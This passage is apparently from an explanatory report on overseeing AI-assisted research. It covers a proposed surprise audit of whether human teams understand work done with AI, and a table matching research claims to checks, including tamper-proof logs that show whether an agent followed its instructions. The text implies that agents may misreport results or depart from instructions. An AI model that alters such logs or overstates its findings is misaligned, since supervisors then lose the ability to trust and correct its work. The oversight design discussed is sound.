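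The auditors study the code, records and results without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up on work they never understood. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. For every important question, at least one team member must have an adequate answer.

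The depth of understanding required depends on the subject.

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, how the work was done | Thorough understanding |
| Key findings, analysis of the results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole knows |

The last row is necessary because nobody can fully explain how large AI models work.

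If the team fails, development of that piece of work stops, and the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the department responsible can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would face no punishment, to discourage cheating and scapegoating.

A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that would. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. One failure shows that a problem exists, but measuring how common it is would take many more audits.

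Passing doesn't mean that the research is right. Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension, though they say auditors should mention them. A team could pass by explaining every detail of an experiment that proves nothing. Correct work that no human can explain, however, would fail. Bodkin and colleagues accept this because they think approval without understanding is meaningless. Bainbridge described the same trade-off, in which the machine has to work in a way that people can follow, even if another way would be better.

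No company has yet tried these audits, and the proposal's example cases are fictional. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 150 hours of the company's time and 1,000 hours of the auditors', or more than 45 per audit. The pilot could show whether two auditors give the same grades and whether the process is practical. But if it found few gaps in understanding, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work well or the audits missed the gaps.

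Bodkin and colleagues also expect that people would check more carefully if they knew they might be audited. The aviation experiments they cite, described earlier, support this only weakly.

### Matching the check to the claim

A research result usually combines several claims that need different checks. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more reliable because it removes misleading examples from the data. The reviewer can ask separately whether the code removes those examples, whether the reported numbers came from that code, whether the improvement holds on new data, and whether removing the examples caused the improvement.

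| Claim | Check | What the reviewer must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Proof assistant | Whether the formal statement means what the paper claims |
| The code does what the plan describes | Tests written independently of the agent | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| The numbers came from the experiment | Rerun with the same code and data | Whether the experiment was sound |
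| The method works better | One test on data the agent never saw | Whether those data resemble real use |
| The proposed cause explains the effect | A new experiment that changes only that cause | Whether anything else changed too |
| The result is new | Search of earlier work, with AI help | Whether a similar result makes this one redundant |
| The agent followed its instructions | Logs that the agent can't alter | Whether the instructions covered the situation |
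| The question was worth asking | No shortcut | All of it |

The first four checks need much less skill than the research itself, so a weaker reviewer can rely on them most. The check on causes is harder. In the example, removing the misleading examples also shrinks the dataset, so a fair comparison would remove the same number of ordinary examples from another copy. A supervisor who didn't think of this could approve a false explanation of a real improvement. A critic might suggest the missing comparison, which the supervisor could then have an agent run.

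The supervisor can also approve only part of what the agent claims. If the improvement holds on new data but nobody has tested the explanation, the team can adopt the method and record the cause as unknown. This matters most when other projects would build on the explanation, because an agent that assumed it was correct might spend weeks looking for better ways to remove examples when something else had caused the improvement.
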